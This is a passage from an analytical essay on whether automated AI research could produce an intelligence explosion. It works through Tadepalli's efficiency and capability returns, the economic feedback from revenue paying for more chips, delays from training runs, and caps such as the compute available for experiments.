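(1/h)^(1/(1 − ε)) times what people would produce alone

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and ε measures how easily one task makes up for another. Setting ε to 0 gives Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main value is 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the economy.

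| Tasks left to people | Ceiling under Amdahl's law | Ceiling with ε at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 times | 22 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

These ceilings differ so much that we can infer little from the human share alone about how much it would slow research. Reaching them would also take far more AI labour than any company has. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

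Most growth models don't make this distinction, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. In the new model, an explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable, and the slower kind of progress determines the outcome. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it only becomes more capable, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

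Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. The efficiency return is how many times AI labour on fixed chips doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is how many times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in research.

Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. The capability return is based on METR's time horizons. Using the lengths of METR's test tasks as a guide to research work, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli then removes the part of the time-horizon trend that came from more training compute and gets a capability return of 3.45.

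Both numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them, and both returns were above 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on the pace of efficiency gains. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

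The capability estimate is probably too high because it assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. People may keep some difficult tasks that can take only minutes, such as deciding which experiment to run next or whether to abandon a project.

Anthropic's index of its own research offers a rough check. At Tadepalli's rate, the share of work left to people would fall by about 72% in six months. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter, from about 99% to 74%. Using that slower rate in Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability return to about 0.8, which would make human tasks a tighter limit than efficiency. The index could understate what Claude can do, since staff may not yet hand over all the work it is capable of, and six months is a short period. But the comparison is a good reason to doubt that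 capability is well above the threshold.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, so we can't use it to judge whether efficiency is a tighter limit than a shortage of experiments. The human share always stays above zero in the model, so it doesn't cover research done entirely by AI.

### When better AI pays for more chips

So far the number of chips has been fixed, but the model by Davidson and colleagues also lets revenue from better AI pay for more of them. Its technological feedback runs between fields as well as within AI research. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more software researchers. Growth becomes explosive if

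T + E > D

where T is the strength of the technological feedback, E is the strength of the economic feedback, and D is the strength of diminishing returns to research.

A simple case with only software research shows how the terms combine. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually earns enough to increase the number of chips by c%. With fully automated research, the condition in the growth model becomes

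λ + λc > β

The first λ represents the extra AI researchers that fit on existing chips, λc those that run on new chips, and β the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If r is 0.7, progress slows when the number of chips is fixed, but accelerates if c is above about 0.43, which means each doubling of efficiency has to pay for about 35% more chips.

New chips can run both AI researchers and experiments, so this route also eases the shortage of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that higher output can pay for collecting more data.

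AI can still overcome the bottlenecks in this model if it takes over new tasks fast enough. Under Tadepalli's capability condition, "fast enough" might mean that the ceiling set by human tasks more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent evidence. The odds are higher for the slower routes, which have to wait for new factories.

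### Months of training

A better training method does not produce a better AI researcher until a company has trained a model with it, and a frontier training run can take three months or more. This delay would matter more as research got faster.

Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient, the company could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If every generation did the same, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about seven, and all the runs together would take no more than 90 days.

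Measured in doublings, about a third of each gain goes into shortening training runs instead of improving models. If better models were the only way to expand the effective research population, this would lower an r of 1.5 to about 1, and progress would barely accelerate. Eth and Davidson accept that it might not be possible to keep shortening runs without slowing progress in this way. Ord's objection also applies, since generation times are unlikely to shrink towards zero. A method that needs fewer training steps can shorten a run, but one that only reduces the number of chips each step uses may not.

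Researchers could also improve AI without a new main training run. Chan and colleagues suggest further training, and Eth and Davidson propose better prompts, better software around the model, and changes to parts of a trained model. These methods could produce gains in days, but nobody knows how much they could improve AI before it needed a new main run.

Companies also choose how long to train a model. A longer run can take advantage of cheap chips, but the finished model is out of date sooner. If AI were improving very quickly, a company would have a strong reason to finish early, perhaps by moving chips from experiments to training. That would leave fewer chips for finding the next improvement.

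Progress can accelerate even if training never gets shorter. Suppose a new generation of automated researchers arrives every three months, λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and algorithmic efficiency doubles three times in the first three months. In the growth model, efficiency then doubles about four times in the second three months, five times in the third, and between seven and eight times in the fourth. That makes about 20 doublings in a year, which would take more than seven years at the current rate of one every four and a half months. If new models took no time to train, efficiency in the same equations would reach infinity in less than five months. Long training runs therefore greatly change the most extreme forecasts, but years of progress could still happen in one year if no other limit prevents it first.

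### Caps, delays and problems AI could solve

A shortage of compute for experiments is the most likely cap on the speed-up. If researchers need frontier-sized experiments and can't replace them with careful thought, more AI labour soon stops helping. Better algorithms would not solve this if experiments had to keep growing with the frontier model. This cap would last until more chips arrived. People could also cap the speed-up for as long as they chose by keeping certain decisions for themselves, such as whether to approve expensive training runs.

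Training time and chip production mainly affect how long each round of improvement takes, not how much better AI gets in each round. But a long enough delay can prevent an intelligence explosion, just as a cap on improvement could. If most of the acceleration has to wait for new factories, it may be too slow to fit years of progress into months.

Automated researchers could work on the other limits by looking for better ways to coordinate large teams, predict full-size results from small experiments, and do the tasks that still need a person. Trammell's question applies to all of these, because the solutions have to arrive about as fast as the workforce grows. The first automated researchers may also be worst at the skills they need to improve. For example, agents that keep proposing the same experiments may also keep proposing the same fixes for that repetition.
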